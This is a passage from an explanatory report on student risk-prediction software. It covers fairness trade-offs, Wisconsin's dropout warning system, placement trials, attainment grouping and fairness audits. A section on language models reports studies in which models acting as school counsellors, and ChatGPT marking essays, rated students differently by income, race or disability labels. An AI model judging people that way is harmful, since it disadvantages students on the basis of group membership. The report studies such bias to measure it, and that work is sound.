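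A short calculation shows why. Write *P* for the average score of failing students and *N* for the average score of successful ones. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so

*b* = *bP* + (1 − *b*)*N*.

If *P* is 0.6, a base rate of 10% makes *N* equal to 0.044, and a base rate of 30% makes it 0.171. The only values that work for both base rates are *P* = 1 and *N* = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the three conditions can hold approximately only if the predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof does not depend on using a computer, so a teacher who sorts students by hand faces the same conflict.

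Better predictions narrow the gap in false-alarm rates, so the conflict does not excuse every gap. If the software in the example caught 90% of failing students in each group with a precision of 90%, the false-alarm rates would be 1.1% and 4.3%. A vendor who attributes a gap to base rates should therefore show how much of the gap those rates explain.

### Predicting who graduates

*Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) measured these gaps in a national survey of American students who were in tenth grade in 2002. The data set has 15,244 students who attended a four-year college, though the main results leave out those with missing answers. The researchers used 27 features, including grades, family background and facts about each student's high school, to predict who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing school. They trained a decision tree,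 a random forest, a logistic regression and a support vector machine on 80% of the students, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with 30 random splits.

The four models had similar accuracy, averaging 77%. The table shows the random forest's errors, where a flag is a prediction that a student would not finish. The last column is calculated from the study's other figures.

| Group | Did not earn a degree | False alarms, as a share of graduates | Missed students, as a share of non-graduates | Placed correctly |
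|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 28% | 12% | 65% | 73% |
| Asian | 27% | 6% | 73% | 76% |
| Hispanic | 37% | 21% | 28% | 76% |
| Black | 44% | 19% | 33% | 75% |

Gándara and colleagues write that the models were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. But by these figures, the model was about equally accurate for every group, though its errors differed. It predicted failure for many Black and Hispanic students who went on to graduate, and graduation for most of the white and Asian students who did not.

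The model predicted that 40% of Black students would not finish, slightly below the true figure of 44%. It flagged far too few white students, predicting that 16% would not finish when the true figure was 28%, and far too few Asian students. Although the total for Black students was nearly right, about one in four of those it flagged did finish. In the other three groups, between a third and a half of flagged students finished.

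Which students the errors harm depends on how the college uses the predictions. In admissions, they would count against Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. In advising, they would direct help towards Black and Hispanic students, including many who did not need it. Among students who were going to leave without a degree, they would miss about two-thirds of the white students and nearly three-quarters of the Asian students. Gándara and colleagues worry that even the extra help could do harm if staff come to see minority students as likely to fail.

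The researchers then tried four ways to reduce the gaps. Giving more weight in training to successful students from disadvantaged groups barely helped. Altering the other features so that they revealed less about race helped more, especially for Black students. The two methods that built a fairness rule into the training did best. Gándara and Anahideh report that this kind of correction cut the false-alarm rate for Hispanic students from 21% to about 2%. But a model that flags hardly anyone also has a low false-alarm rate, so a college would need to see how many struggling Hispanic students the corrected model missed.

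No method closed the gaps on every criterion. Most methods lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, but one raised it by 10 to 17 points. A fairness rule normally restricts a model and makes it slightly less accurate, so this increase is odd and needs repeating. The methods also required the researchers to combine white and Asian students into one group and everyone else into another, which hid differences within each group. The models were built for research and covered students who started college about twenty years ago, so a current commercial product may have larger or smaller gaps.

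### One model, opposite verdicts

*Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023), a study of Virginia's community colleges, shows how much the choice of criterion matters. The researchers built one model to predict whether a student would get at least a C in a course and another to predict whether a student would earn a degree or certificate. Neither model used race as a feature. They tested the course model on about 754,000 records from 2019, each for one student in one course.

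The course model overestimated Black students' risk when judged by error rates, as most earlier studies of such models had found, but underestimated it when judged by calibration. Black students did worse than white students at nearly every level of predicted risk. Among students with the lowest 30% of scores, 47.2% of the Black students and 53.8% of the white students completed the course. If the college helped only the lowest-scoring tenth of students, correcting the underestimate would increase the number of Black students helped by 23% and reduce the number of white students helped by 14%.

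The two findings are compatible. Black students had lower scores on average, so more of those who would succeed fell below the cut-off. But their scores still overestimated how often they would complete the course.

Bird and colleagues give more weight to calibration because colleges mostly use such models to offer help, and a calibration gap means that some Black students miss out while white students at lower risk are offered help. This is a good argument for tutoring or advising, but it is much weaker when a flag leads to a lower maths group, because the student who loses most there is a capable one flagged by mistake.

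### Which groups researchers have studied

In *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, Baker and Hawn reviewed the evidence on many groups of students and found that researchers had concentrated on race, sex and nationality. They suggest also checking characteristics that neither a student nor a teacher can change, such as disability, first language and parents' education.

Results for sex are mixed. One model of graduation raised more false alarms for men, several models of dropout from online courses worked less well for women, and another study found differences of about one percentage point. Results for place are also mixed. Programs that detect boredom or confusion from students' behaviour in software worked best for new students from the same kind of area (urban, suburban or rural) as those in the training data. Race and income did not fully explain this. However, a model that recognised types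 of classroom questions worked equally well in urban and other schools.

Nationality made a clearer difference in some studies that Baker and Hawn describe. A model trained on American students predicted test results well in other rich countries but less well in poorer ones. An automatic essay marker scored Chinese students higher than human markers did, and scored speakers of Arabic and Hindi lower.

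There is very little evidence about other groups. One study of more than 14,000 undergraduates included only 44 Indigenous students, too few for its models to work reliably. Another found that models tended to overestimate disabled students' chances of passing, which would leave some without help. Its evidence for a difference in accuracy was weak. Baker and Hawn found no studies of bias against transgender or non-binary students, speakers of different dialects, the children of migrant workers or religious minorities. Nearly all the research came from the United States.

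Broad categories can also hide unequal errors. Researchers usually treat Asian Americans as one group, though Japanese American and Cambodian American students may have very different experiences of school. A low average false-alarm rate for the whole category, such as the 6% in Gándara and colleagues' study, may not hold for every community within it.

### Where unequal errors come from

Different base rates explain some of the unequal errors, but not all. In Gándara and colleagues' study, Hispanic students had slightly more false alarms than Black students despite a lower base rate. Jeong, Wu and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *Who Gets the Benefit of the Doubt?*, using a survey of more than 20,000 American high-school students to predict who would be in the top half in ninth-grade maths. The model did not use race as a feature. Among students who were actually in the top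 half, it wrongly placed 37% of Black, Hispanic and Native American students in the bottom half, compared with 21% of white and Asian students. Its overall accuracy was 75% for both groups.

Jeong and colleagues then removed some of the low-scoring Black, Hispanic and Native American students from the data to make the base rates more alike. The gap in this error fell from 16 percentage points to 11.

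A second possible cause is a shortage of examples from some groups. If only 40 of the 10,000 students in a college's training data are Indigenous, the model can learn little about what predicts success for Indigenous students. Adding examples did not work well in the larger studies. Bird and colleagues built a model on a sample with extra Black students and found no sign that underrepresentation was causing much of the bias. Jeong and colleagues varied the racial mix of their training data from one extreme to the other and were surprised to find that training only on white and Asian students gave the smallest gaps in error rates. Changing the mix had mostly the same effect as moving the cut-off. A model trained on students with higher marks predicted higher marks for everyone, so it put fewer strong students in the bottom half and more weak ones in the top half.

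More examples help only if the features are informative, and the same feature can mean different things in different groups. Gándara and Anahideh cite research showing that American college entrance exams predict performance better for white and Asian students than for Black and Hispanic students. When Bird and colleagues trained separate course models for Black and white students, age was the second most important feature for white students and the tenth for Black students. A single model is a compromise between the two patterns, and white students influence it more because there are more of them.

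Colleges may also have less data on one group. Black students in Virginia had shorter enrolment histories, and the bias was more than twice as large among first-time students as among returning ones. A college could reduce this problem by waiting until students have some grades, but they would then get help later, as with the Open University forecasts.

Unequal errors are hardest to detect when the outcome a model predicts reflects past unequal treatment. Baker and Hawn give the example of a model that predicts school violence from discipline records. If staff write up Black students for behaviour they overlook in white students, the model learns to predict who gets written up. Similarly, suppose an instructor fails ten students from one group who had learned enough to pass, and software had flagged all ten. The college's records would count all ten flags as correct, so comparing false-alarm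 rates between groups would not expose the problem. An outside exam or a second marker could reveal it, but a more accurate model of the same grades would only reproduce it.

Some kinds of data seem to reflect this history more than others. Baker and Hawn describe a study in which models using background data wrongly predicted lower grades for several groups, including first-generation and poorer students. The models became fairer when they used only clicks and survey answers. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), a review of language models in education, reports that in a study by Idowu and colleagues, institutional records were the main source of bias by disability, age and gender. But click data can make students who study offline look idle.

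### Does leaving race out help?

Deleting race from the data, many people's first suggestion, does not guarantee equal errors. Jeong and colleagues' model never had race as an input, yet its errors were still unequal. Other features carried some of the same information. The five that revealed most about race were first language, family income, one parent's marital status, and the other parent's education and occupation. Removing these five cut the gap from 16 points to 11, with almost no loss of accuracy. Removing every feature about parents and family circumstances cut it to 9 points, but accuracy fell from 75% to about 71%.

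*Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?* (Yu, Lee and Kizilcec) is the largest direct test of removing such attributes from a model. It used data on 93,457 campus students and 24,198 online students at a large American public university. Its models predicted which students would not return after a year, with and without four attributes: sex, underrepresented minority status, first-generation college status and high financial need. For campus students, the better type of model was 83.9% accurate and identified 54.1% of dropouts either way. For online students, accuracy was 75.8% with the four attributes and 75.6% without them. The gaps between groups were also about the same.

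The four facts made so little difference mainly because they predicted very little by themselves. A student's first-term grades and course load are much better predictors of whether she will come back. Adding the four facts moved first-generation campus students slightly towards lower risk in the ranking, contrary to the fear that such features always count against disadvantaged students. They moved down by an average of 62 places in a list of more than 14,000, and other students moved up. Yu and colleagues consider this small correction a reason to include the features.

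In Virginia, adding race reduced the calibration gap in the course model without any meaningful loss of accuracy, but widened the gap in the degree model. The effects differed even though the same researchers had built both models from the same colleges' records, so a result from one model is a poor guide to what will happen in another.

Accuracy alone therefore cannot justify including race, but a second argument is that including it can make selection fairer. Yu and colleagues cite an artificial admissions example by the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and others in which a model that used applicants' race selected more fairly and no less efficiently. Such a model can weigh the same test score differently for students who had different opportunities.

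Opponents reply that a student should not start college with a higher risk score because earlier students of her race dropped out. She may be more likely to succeed than they were because of obstacles she has overcome. Baker and colleagues, who would use demographic data only to check whether a model is fair, add that racial categories are crude.

On the present evidence, leaving race out of the model is a sensible starting point for most colleges. It seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, and it avoids telling a student that her race raised her risk score. Colleges still have to collect data on race, because they can't calculate the error rates in this section without it. If a check shows that the model underestimates one group's risk, and a flag brings students help, as in the Virginia course model, the case for including race becomes much stronger. The case is weaker if a flag keeps students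 out of harder classes.

### Language models that judge or advise students

A school that asks a language model for advice may introduce group differences without training a model itself. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing differently depending on the student's described race, social class and school. *Compounding Disadvantage* (2026), an audit of explanations that language models write for Indian and American students, cites earlier studies in which mentioning a disability led to worse responses. Similarly, in the essay experiment with "unmotivated" and "learning-disabled" writers, a description of the student could change the feedback.

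The most thorough recent test is *Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told six models to act as an experienced school counsellor and gave them 900 short descriptions of students. Each description appeared in 15 versions that differed only in how they identified the student, either as "a student" or as a member of a group, such as low-income students or Hispanic male students. The models gave 243,000 answers to questions about college plans, advanced classes, discipline and other matters, each chosen from four options that the researchers scored from 1 to 4.

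Family income made the most consistent difference. When the description contained almost nothing except the label, the models rated the future prospects of low-income students 0.59 points lower than those of "a student", and those of affluent students 0.39 points higher. The gap between low-income and affluent students is almost one point on a four-point scale.

Race had less consistent effects. The models rated the college prospects of Asian students and African American girls higher, but rated Hispanic boys lower for gifted programmes and extracurricular activities. They also underrated immigrant students for gifted programmes when the models had no marks to use. When a description was vaguely negative, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models rated nearly every named group more favourably than someone described only as "a student". Adamczyk and colleagues suggest that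 some of this favourable treatment comes from training meant to remove prejudice.

Specific information reduced the bias. The average difference from "a student", in either direction, was 0.19 points with vague descriptions and 0.07 with concrete facts such as grades and attendance. For labels about income and social class, it fell from 0.31 points with the label alone to 0.08 when average grades and attendance were added. A teacher who asks for advice should therefore supply the student's marks and leave out the family's income. This may not be enough, because models inferred social class from names in research cited by Adamczyk and colleagues.

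The 0.59-point difference probably overstates what would happen in a real school, where a counsellor has more information than a label and can ask questions. The models had to choose a letter and had no way to request more information. The researchers did not test disability or whether the advice changed what any student did. Still, the vague descriptions in the experiment are most realistic in the first weeks, when a school often knows very little about a student.

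The six models differed widely in bias. GPT-5.2 showed the least, with a statistically significant difference for only one of the 14 groups, working-class students. Grok 4.1 Fast had the largest gap between poor and affluent students. DeepSeek Reasoner favoured every racial group over "a student" and, unlike the others, stayed biased when it had concrete facts. A school would have to run the check again if it or its supplier switched to another model.

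## Whether acting on the tiers helps students

Even a perfectly accurate list does nothing for students if nobody acts on it. The case for using tiers to direct help has four premises:

1. The software finds students who will struggle.
2. Help exists that would improve their results.
3. A flag gets that help to them.
4. The help does more good than it would if the school handed it out without individual scores.

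Most published evaluations test only the first premise. The fourth is easy to overlook because a school that tutors its flagged students and sees their results improve may conclude that the software works, when it might have done equally well by tutoring everyone who had failed a maths test. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) applies this reasoning to Wisconsin, where the value of a risk score depends on how much better it finds at-risk students than the state's existing policies do.

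The fullest test of the argument also comes from Wisconsin. The state scored its students for a decade. For *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 of these students from eighth grade to the end of high school.

### Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System

About 90% of Wisconsin students finish high school on time, one of the highest rates in the United States, but in 2019–20 the rate was 94% for white students and 75% for Black students. In 2011 the state's education department asked for $20 million in grants for struggling districts. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, reports in *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* that Governor Scott Walker cut the grants along with nearly $800 million of other school funding, and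 the department looked for a technical solution instead.

The department launched the Dropout Early Warning System in 2012. The system used the previous year's records to give students in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100, meant as their percentage chance of graduating on time. Its models used more than 40 features, including attendance, suspensions, changes of school, state test scores, race, sex, disability and whether the family's income was low enough for free or reduced-price school lunches. Other features described the student's year group, such as its average test scores and share of non-white students.

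Each year, the department trained a new model for each grade on the five most recent year groups whose outcomes it knew. For the 2020–21 eighth-grade model, it used data from students who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* gives a cut-off of 78.5 and a margin of error around each score, about 3 points for most students. With that margin, a student who scored 70 was high risk (red), because even 73 is below the cut-off. A student who scored 77 was moderate risk (yellow), because the range from 74 to 80 includes the cut-off, and a student who scored 85 was low risk (green). Staff could also see separate ratings for attendance, discipline, changes of school and test scores, so a counsellor could tell whether a high-risk student had, for example, missed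 more than 20 days.

The table uses the graduation rates that Perdomo and colleagues found for each tier. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Tier | Share of students | Graduated on time | Did not, per 1,000 students in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | 11% | just under 70% | about 33 |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 6% | 83% | about 10 |
| Low risk (green) | 83% | 97% | about 25 |

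Red students were about ten times as likely as green students not to graduate on time, so the system did sort students by risk. But about 70% of red students graduated on time, and about half of the students who did not were in other tiers.

The Markup reported that when the system predicted a student would not graduate on time, it was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time. This is close to the figure in the table. However, the system gave a red label to any student who scored below about 75, and by the state's own numbers many of these students would probably graduate, so the label was not really a prediction that they would not graduate on time. People who saw only the label "high risk", and not the score, could not tell this.

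The scores were also too pessimistic. The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar students had graduated on time, but about 80% of non-white students with that score graduated on time, as did an even larger share of white students.

### Why Black students could be flagged more often and still come later in the queue

The Markup reported that the system's predictions were wrong significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students, and that the state had known since 2021 that they were unfair. But Perdomo and colleagues found the predictions more accurate for non-white students.

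Both findings can be true if the first means that the system flagged a larger share of Black graduates than of white graduates. Perdomo and colleagues measured calibration, which can show a disparity in the opposite direction, as it did for the Virginia course model. The scores were too low for both groups, but more so for white students. Where the true graduation rate was 80%, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students around 60.

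Suppose a white student with a score of 35 and a Black student with a score of 60 are both in the red tier, and each has an 80% chance of graduating. A counsellor who starts with the lowest score, as the system encouraged, sees the white student first and may never get to the Black student. Black students could therefore receive more false alarms and still wait longer for help than white students at equal risk. Perdomo and colleagues found the same pattern for low-income students and students with disabilities, but could not tell whether it had widened the gaps in graduation.

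The department's spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, denied that the system was racist and called it "math that reflects our systems". She argued that the department needed such tools because the education system was unequal. That is a reasonable defence of measuring risk by group, but it does not explain why equally at-risk students should have such different scores.

### Students' accounts of the label

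Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, two Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, learned about the system from a reporter near the end of their third year. In a first-person article for The Markup, Newton wrote that the words "high risk" do not motivate students to graduate. Townsend was shocked that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. She wanted the state to use its figures to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas, like those she had attended in the north of the city.

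Kennise Perry, who had a difficult childhood and thought her schools had probably considered her high risk, told The Markup, "You're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." She credited her success to people who cared about her and gave her a second chance. An early warning system is meant to bring students that kind of attention, so her account supports its aim as well as the objection to its label.

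Townsend and Newton went through most of school without knowing about the system, so during that time the label could have affected their work only through staff.

### What schools did with the list

The state recommended that schools attend to red students first, but let the schools decide what to do. Login records for 2018 to 2021 show that staff in about two-thirds of districts opened the system at least once a year. Logins can overstate use, though. Of the 80 districts that replied to a survey by The Markup, only 38% said they used the predictions. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" said Sara Croney, a district superintendent.

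A flag did not always lead to ordinary help, either. Middle schools in Racine once used the system to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, which included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom. A student placed there by a false alarm could have lost teaching time because of a score meant to help her graduate.

### Whether the red label raised graduation rates

Red students graduate less often than yellow students because they were at greater risk to begin with, so comparing the two tiers cannot show whether the label helped. Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity, as researchers in Massachusetts did to study labels based on test scores. This method compares students just above and just below a cutoff. With a margin of 3 points, a student who scores 75.4 is red and one who scores 75.6 is yellow, though the two are practically alike.

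The researchers compared 1,888 students within one point of the cut-off, in districts that used the system every year. Those just inside the red tier were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2 to about 12 points, so the label may have helped a great deal or not at all. Moving from green to yellow had a smaller estimated benefit of 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

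The students on each side of the cut-off had similar attendance and backgrounds, which supports the comparison. The size of the estimate is less certain because it depends on which students are included. It fell to 2.4 points when the researchers included students up to two points from the cut-off, and rose to 5.7 when they halved the range. It was also smaller among non-white students (1.8 points) and low-income students (2.8 points), whom the state most wanted to help, but the intervals around these estimates are too wide to show a real difference.

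The Markup, which had access to the findings before publication, reported that the system "has had no effect on graduation rates" for students it labelled high risk. The published analysis does not support that wording, because a comparison with this much uncertainty would produce a statistically significant result only about 30% of the time if the true gain were 5 points. García Mathewson was more careful in a later Markup article, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, and wrote that the researchers could not rule out an effect of zero.

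The estimate combines any benefit from extra help with any damage from stigma or lower expectations, and the interval makes a net loss of more than 2 points look unlikely. The red label was therefore probably not strongly self-fulfilling for students near this cut-off. The comparison does not measure the label's effect on students well inside the red tier, such as one with a score of 40.

Perdomo and colleagues ran a second test for effects on students at any score. They built one model of graduation from the students' features and another that also included the system's scores and labels. If the labels had changed what happened to students, the second model should have predicted better, but the two performed almost identically. This suggests little or no effect. However, the test relies on similar students receiving different scores in different years, and those scores may have varied too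 little to reveal an effect.

### Sending help to schools instead of individuals

Perdomo and colleagues then examined the fourth premise by asking whether Wisconsin needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on everything known about each student and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as average test scores, spending per student and local income. They tested both on about 40,000 students and looked at the 11% with the lowest scores from each model.

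Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the school-level model, so the full model was better at finding students who would not graduate. In the red tier that the state had actually used, just under 70% graduated, about the same as for the school-level model.

The researchers argue that even the full model's advantage may not matter. If each model picks 1,000 students and help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, helping either group produces 50 extra graduates, because students on both lists have plenty of room to improve.

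The argument assumes that help adds the same number of points for every student. If help instead enables one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, helping the students on the full model's list produces about 49 extra graduates, compared with 40 for the school-level list. But help could also have a larger effect on the students on the school-level list, who had better attendance and higher test scores and so may have needed less of it to graduate.

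Nobody knows which assumption fits Wisconsin, but the students at highest risk may not be the ones who gain most from help. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that choosing people by their estimated benefit worked substantially better than choosing them by risk, provided the estimates were reliable. The researchers simulated reliable estimates by giving the model some of the outcomes in advance. A school cannot do this, so it would first need to run an experiment to learn which students its tutoring helps.

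School-level targeting works in Wisconsin because its districts are so segregated. Five of more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the state's dropouts, and over 90% of their students qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. The state could identify those schools without machine learning and then pay for smaller classes or better buildings, which can't be targeted at single students using individual scores.

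The main drawback of a school-level model is that a struggling student in a successful district gets no priority. About 10% of the students tested were not on the school-level model's list even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues reply that these students' schools have fewer struggling students and more staff time for each. But a school-level score also can't help a counsellor choose forty students from her own school, since they all have the same score. A state dividing up money can use school-level scores, but the counsellor needs information about each student, even if it is only attendance and failed courses.

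The researchers think their result may hold in similar Midwestern states, such as Minnesota and Illinois, but warn against applying it to places as different as New York City. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), which compares prediction-based targeting with methods that do not target individuals, gives another reason for caution. To its authors' surprise, targeting individuals still had significant value in their model of a highly segregated city, so segregation alone does not make individual scores redundant.

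### What Wisconsin has done since

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in 2023 and withdrew its data from school dashboards on 12 October. In a letter, the department told districts that it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of staff and students, and that they should use local data in the meantime. The letter did not mention bias or the graduation research. In August 2026 the department's website still carried the notice that it was evaluating the system's future, and the department does not appear to have announced a replacement.

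The on-time graduation rate has since reached a record 92%, in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. This does not show that the state was better off without the system, because most students who graduated in 2025 had started high school in 2021, when schools could still see the scores. The first full intake to start after the withdrawal is due to graduate in 2028.

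### Randomised trials of early warning systems

A randomised trial can test a whole early warning programme, including the meetings and support that go with the list. Faria, Sorensen and colleagues (2017) ran the largest trial described here, reported in *Getting students on track for graduation*. They randomly assigned 73 high schools in three Midwestern states either to adopt the Early Warning Intervention and Monitoring System or to carry on as usual for a year. The schools had 37,671 students in their first or second year.

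| Outcome after one year | Programme schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Missed at least 10% of school time | 10% | 14% |
| Failed at least one course | 21% | 26% |
| Had a low grade average | 17% | 19% |
| Were suspended at least once | 9% | 9% |
| Had too few credits to be on track to graduate | 14% | 14% |

Only the differences in absence and failed courses were statistically significant. In a school with 500 students in these two years, they would mean about 20 fewer students with chronic absence and 25 fewer who failed a course. These gains are worthwhile for a first year and are the best evidence for early warning systems. However, the trial ended before anyone could measure graduation, and the share of students with enough credits, which is closer to graduation, did not change.

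It is also unclear how the programme produced the gains. Nearly all the programme schools followed little of its seven-step process. They were more likely than the comparison schools to have a team responsible for at-risk students, but they did not review data more often or offer more kinds of support. Perhaps the teams used the existing support better. The trial cannot show how much the list contributed, because the comparison schools did not have the list and many also had no such team.

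Perdomo and colleagues omit the fall in failed courses when they summarise this trial, reporting only a small reduction in chronic absence and no effect on other outcomes. They also say that Mac Iver and colleagues (2019) reached similar conclusions in a two-year trial of a ninth-grade programme in 41 schools. That summary may also be incomplete, so readers would do well to check the second trial's own results before counting it as a failure.

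### Placing college students by algorithm

Software has done better in trials when the decision it informs is automatic. Many American colleges use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level courses or must first take remedial ones, which cost money but do not count towards a degree. In *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students*, Bergman, Kopko and Rodríguez (2024) randomly assigned 12,526 students at seven community colleges in New York State to placement by either the usual test or an algorithm.

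The algorithm was a simple regression, trained separately for each college and subject. It used features such as school grades, test scores and years since leaving school, but not race or sex, to estimate a student's chance of getting at least a C in the college-level course. Staff at each college saw how many students would enter the course at different cut-offs, and how many of those would pass. They chose cut-offs they expected to keep pass rates the same.

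| First-term result | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Students whose placement changed | 23% | 55% |
| Effect on placement in the college-level course | +6.6 points | +32 points |
| Effect on enrolling in it | +2.6 points | +14 points |
| Effect on passing it | +1.9 points | +7 points |

Students placed by the algorithm attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits than those placed by the test, who averaged 3.5, and earned 0.56 more college credits. Overall pass rates barely changed. The first students to enter the trial showed the same pattern two and a half years later. Students saved an average of $150 each. The algorithm cost the colleges $140 more per student than the test in the first year, mostly for typing in school records by hand, and about $40 per student to run after that.

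Neither the students nor their instructors knew which method had placed each student, so expectations about algorithms cannot explain the results. Better predictions seem to explain some of the gain. Students whom only the algorithm would have put in the college-level course passed more often than those whom only the test would have put there, by 10 percentage points in maths and 12 in English. The gap in English is unsurprising, because test scores there typically explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed.

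All the groups that Bergman and colleagues examined gained access to college-level courses. In English, Black students gained more than white students. In maths, women gained more than men, but Hispanic students gained less than white students.

The trial shows that an algorithm can sort students better than a weak test, but not that students need sorting. Bergman and colleagues estimated that only 10% of students benefited from remedial maths and 6% from remedial English. If so, a college could get much of the algorithm's benefit without a sophisticated model, by sending nearly everyone to the college-level course. The algorithm also moved 8% of students down in maths and 6% in English, and many of them may have been worse off as a result.

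### Teaching pupils in attainment groups

A tier can also determine which class a child joins, so its value depends partly on whether grouping by attainment helps pupils. The best recent evidence from England is *The Student Grouping Study* (Hodgen, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which followed pupils aged 11 to 13 in 97 secondary schools for two years. Of these schools, 69 taught maths in sets, which are classes grouped by earlier attainment in the subject, and 28 taught it in mixed-attainment classes.

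The table shows how pupils in mixed classes did compared with similar pupils in schools with sets.

| Pupils | Difference in maths (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.03 |
| Low earlier attainment | 0.04 | −0.05 to 0.13 |
| Eligible for free school meals | 0.01 | −0.08 to 0.10 |
| High earlier attainment | −0.14 | −0.25 to −0.03 |

Only the high attainers showed a clear difference, doing worse in mixed classes by the equivalent of about 2 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. The Education Endowment Foundation's *High-attaining maths pupils make more progress when grouped by attainment* equates this to two months' less progress. The foundation, a charity that paid for the study, concludes that sets do not appear to significantly harm low attainers or poorer pupils.

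Pupils in mixed classes were slightly less confident in maths on average than pupils in sets, and the difference was larger among low attainers. This does not fit easily with the fear that a low label discourages children. Sitting beside stronger classmates every day may be more discouraging than being in a low set, though the study did not establish the reason.

Lesson observations suggest why high attainers did better in sets. Lessons in the mixed classes moved at a pace closer to that of bottom sets than top sets, and the harder tasks given to quick pupils often had little to do with the rest of the lesson. A school with mixed classes might therefore close the gap by giving strong pupils better work.

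Marks (2026), in *Does the Student Grouping Study really support a call to back setting?*, objects to treating the study as settling the question in favour of sets. She points out that the schools chose their own way of grouping, the difference for pupils overall was not statistically significant, 29% of pupils dropped out of the analysis, and 40% of the supposedly mixed schools taught their lowest attainers separately. The last problem matters most for low attainers, because it makes the two kinds of school more alike and could hide either a benefit or a harm. Her objections cast less doubt on the result for high attainers, although it too could reflect unmeasured differences between the schools.

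Older research found that low attainers in sets did slightly worse and high attainers slightly better, but Hodgen and colleagues consider much of it dated and of low quality. Stronger evidence for grouping comes from Kenya, where Duflo and colleagues (2011) randomly chose which schools would sort pupils into classes by test score. Bergman and colleagues report that results improved in both the higher-scoring and the lower-scoring classes. Grouping can therefore help weaker pupils, at least where it lets teachers match lessons to the class.

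In English schools, low sets have tended to get less qualified teachers and a narrower curriculum, which would cancel that advantage. The Education Endowment Foundation advises schools that use sets to spread specialist maths teachers across them and to let pupils move when their attainment changes. An earlier English trial tried similar changes, but according to NFER's *Best Practice in Setting*, poor implementation and missing test results left its effect uncertain. Timetables were one obstacle to putting pupils in the right set. Software that updates a child's tier every night would not have removed it, because the school still needs a free place in another class at the same hour.

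## Fairness audits and attempts to correct the models

A fairness audit measures how a system's errors and decisions differ between groups of students. A college can run one on software it did not write, because the audit needs only the scores, the cut-off, the students' outcomes and their group membership. Correcting the differences is harder, and most of the corrections researchers have tested moved errors from one group to another or reduced a gap by making the predictions worse.

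### An audit, step by step

An auditor first records which decision the scores are used for. If a college uses them both to choose which first-year students an adviser calls and to place students in a lower maths course, each use needs its own audit. The auditor also checks what the predicted outcome means. At the Ontario college studied by McConvey and colleagues, "unsuccessful" covers students who failed, withdrew for lack of money or transferred elsewhere. An auditor using this definition will therefore count a strong student who moves to a university as unsuccessful and, if the software did not flag her, as a student it missed.

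The auditor then chooses the groups, including combinations of them. The table shows why combinations matter, using an invented college where 400 students fail. Each cell gives the number of failing students the software missed.

| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| International | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 60 of 200 |
| All | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 120 of 400 |

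The software misses 30% of both men and women, and 30% of both domestic and international students. An audit that checked one characteristic at a time would find no gap, although domestic women are twice as likely as domestic men to be missed. Missing data can prevent even an audit of a single characteristic. The Ontario college had data for only 47% of students on whether they were the first in their family to attend college, so McConvey and colleagues could not audit the software on that characteristic.

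Fairness criteria conflict, so the auditor has to choose which error to compare between groups of students. This might be missed students if the model is used to choose who gets a call from an adviser, or false alarms if it is used to place students in a lower maths course. The auditor measures that error at the cut-off the college uses.

The gap in error rates between groups should be reported with a confidence interval. Suppose the software misses 8 of 20 failing students in a small group (40%) and 60 of 200 in a large one (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 9 points in the small group's favour to 32 points against it. With ten times as many students and the same percentages, the interval would run from 3 to 17 points against the small group. Precision here depends on the number of failing students, so a group of 100 with a 20% failure rate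 gives the auditor only 20 students to work with.

Finally, she checks what staff do with the flags. If advisers reach 40 of 50 flagged students in one group but only 25 of 50 in another, perhaps because they phone when the second group is at work, the second group gets less help despite having the same number of flags. Only a record of what staff did with each flag would show this. The Ontario researchers had no such record, so some students in their data may have succeeded because of help the researchers didn't know about.

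### ABROCA, and what it hides

Research papers often report a measure called ABROCA instead of the error rates at one cut-off. ABROCA is based on the ROC curve, which plots the share of failing students flagged against the share of successful students flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under this curve is the AUC.

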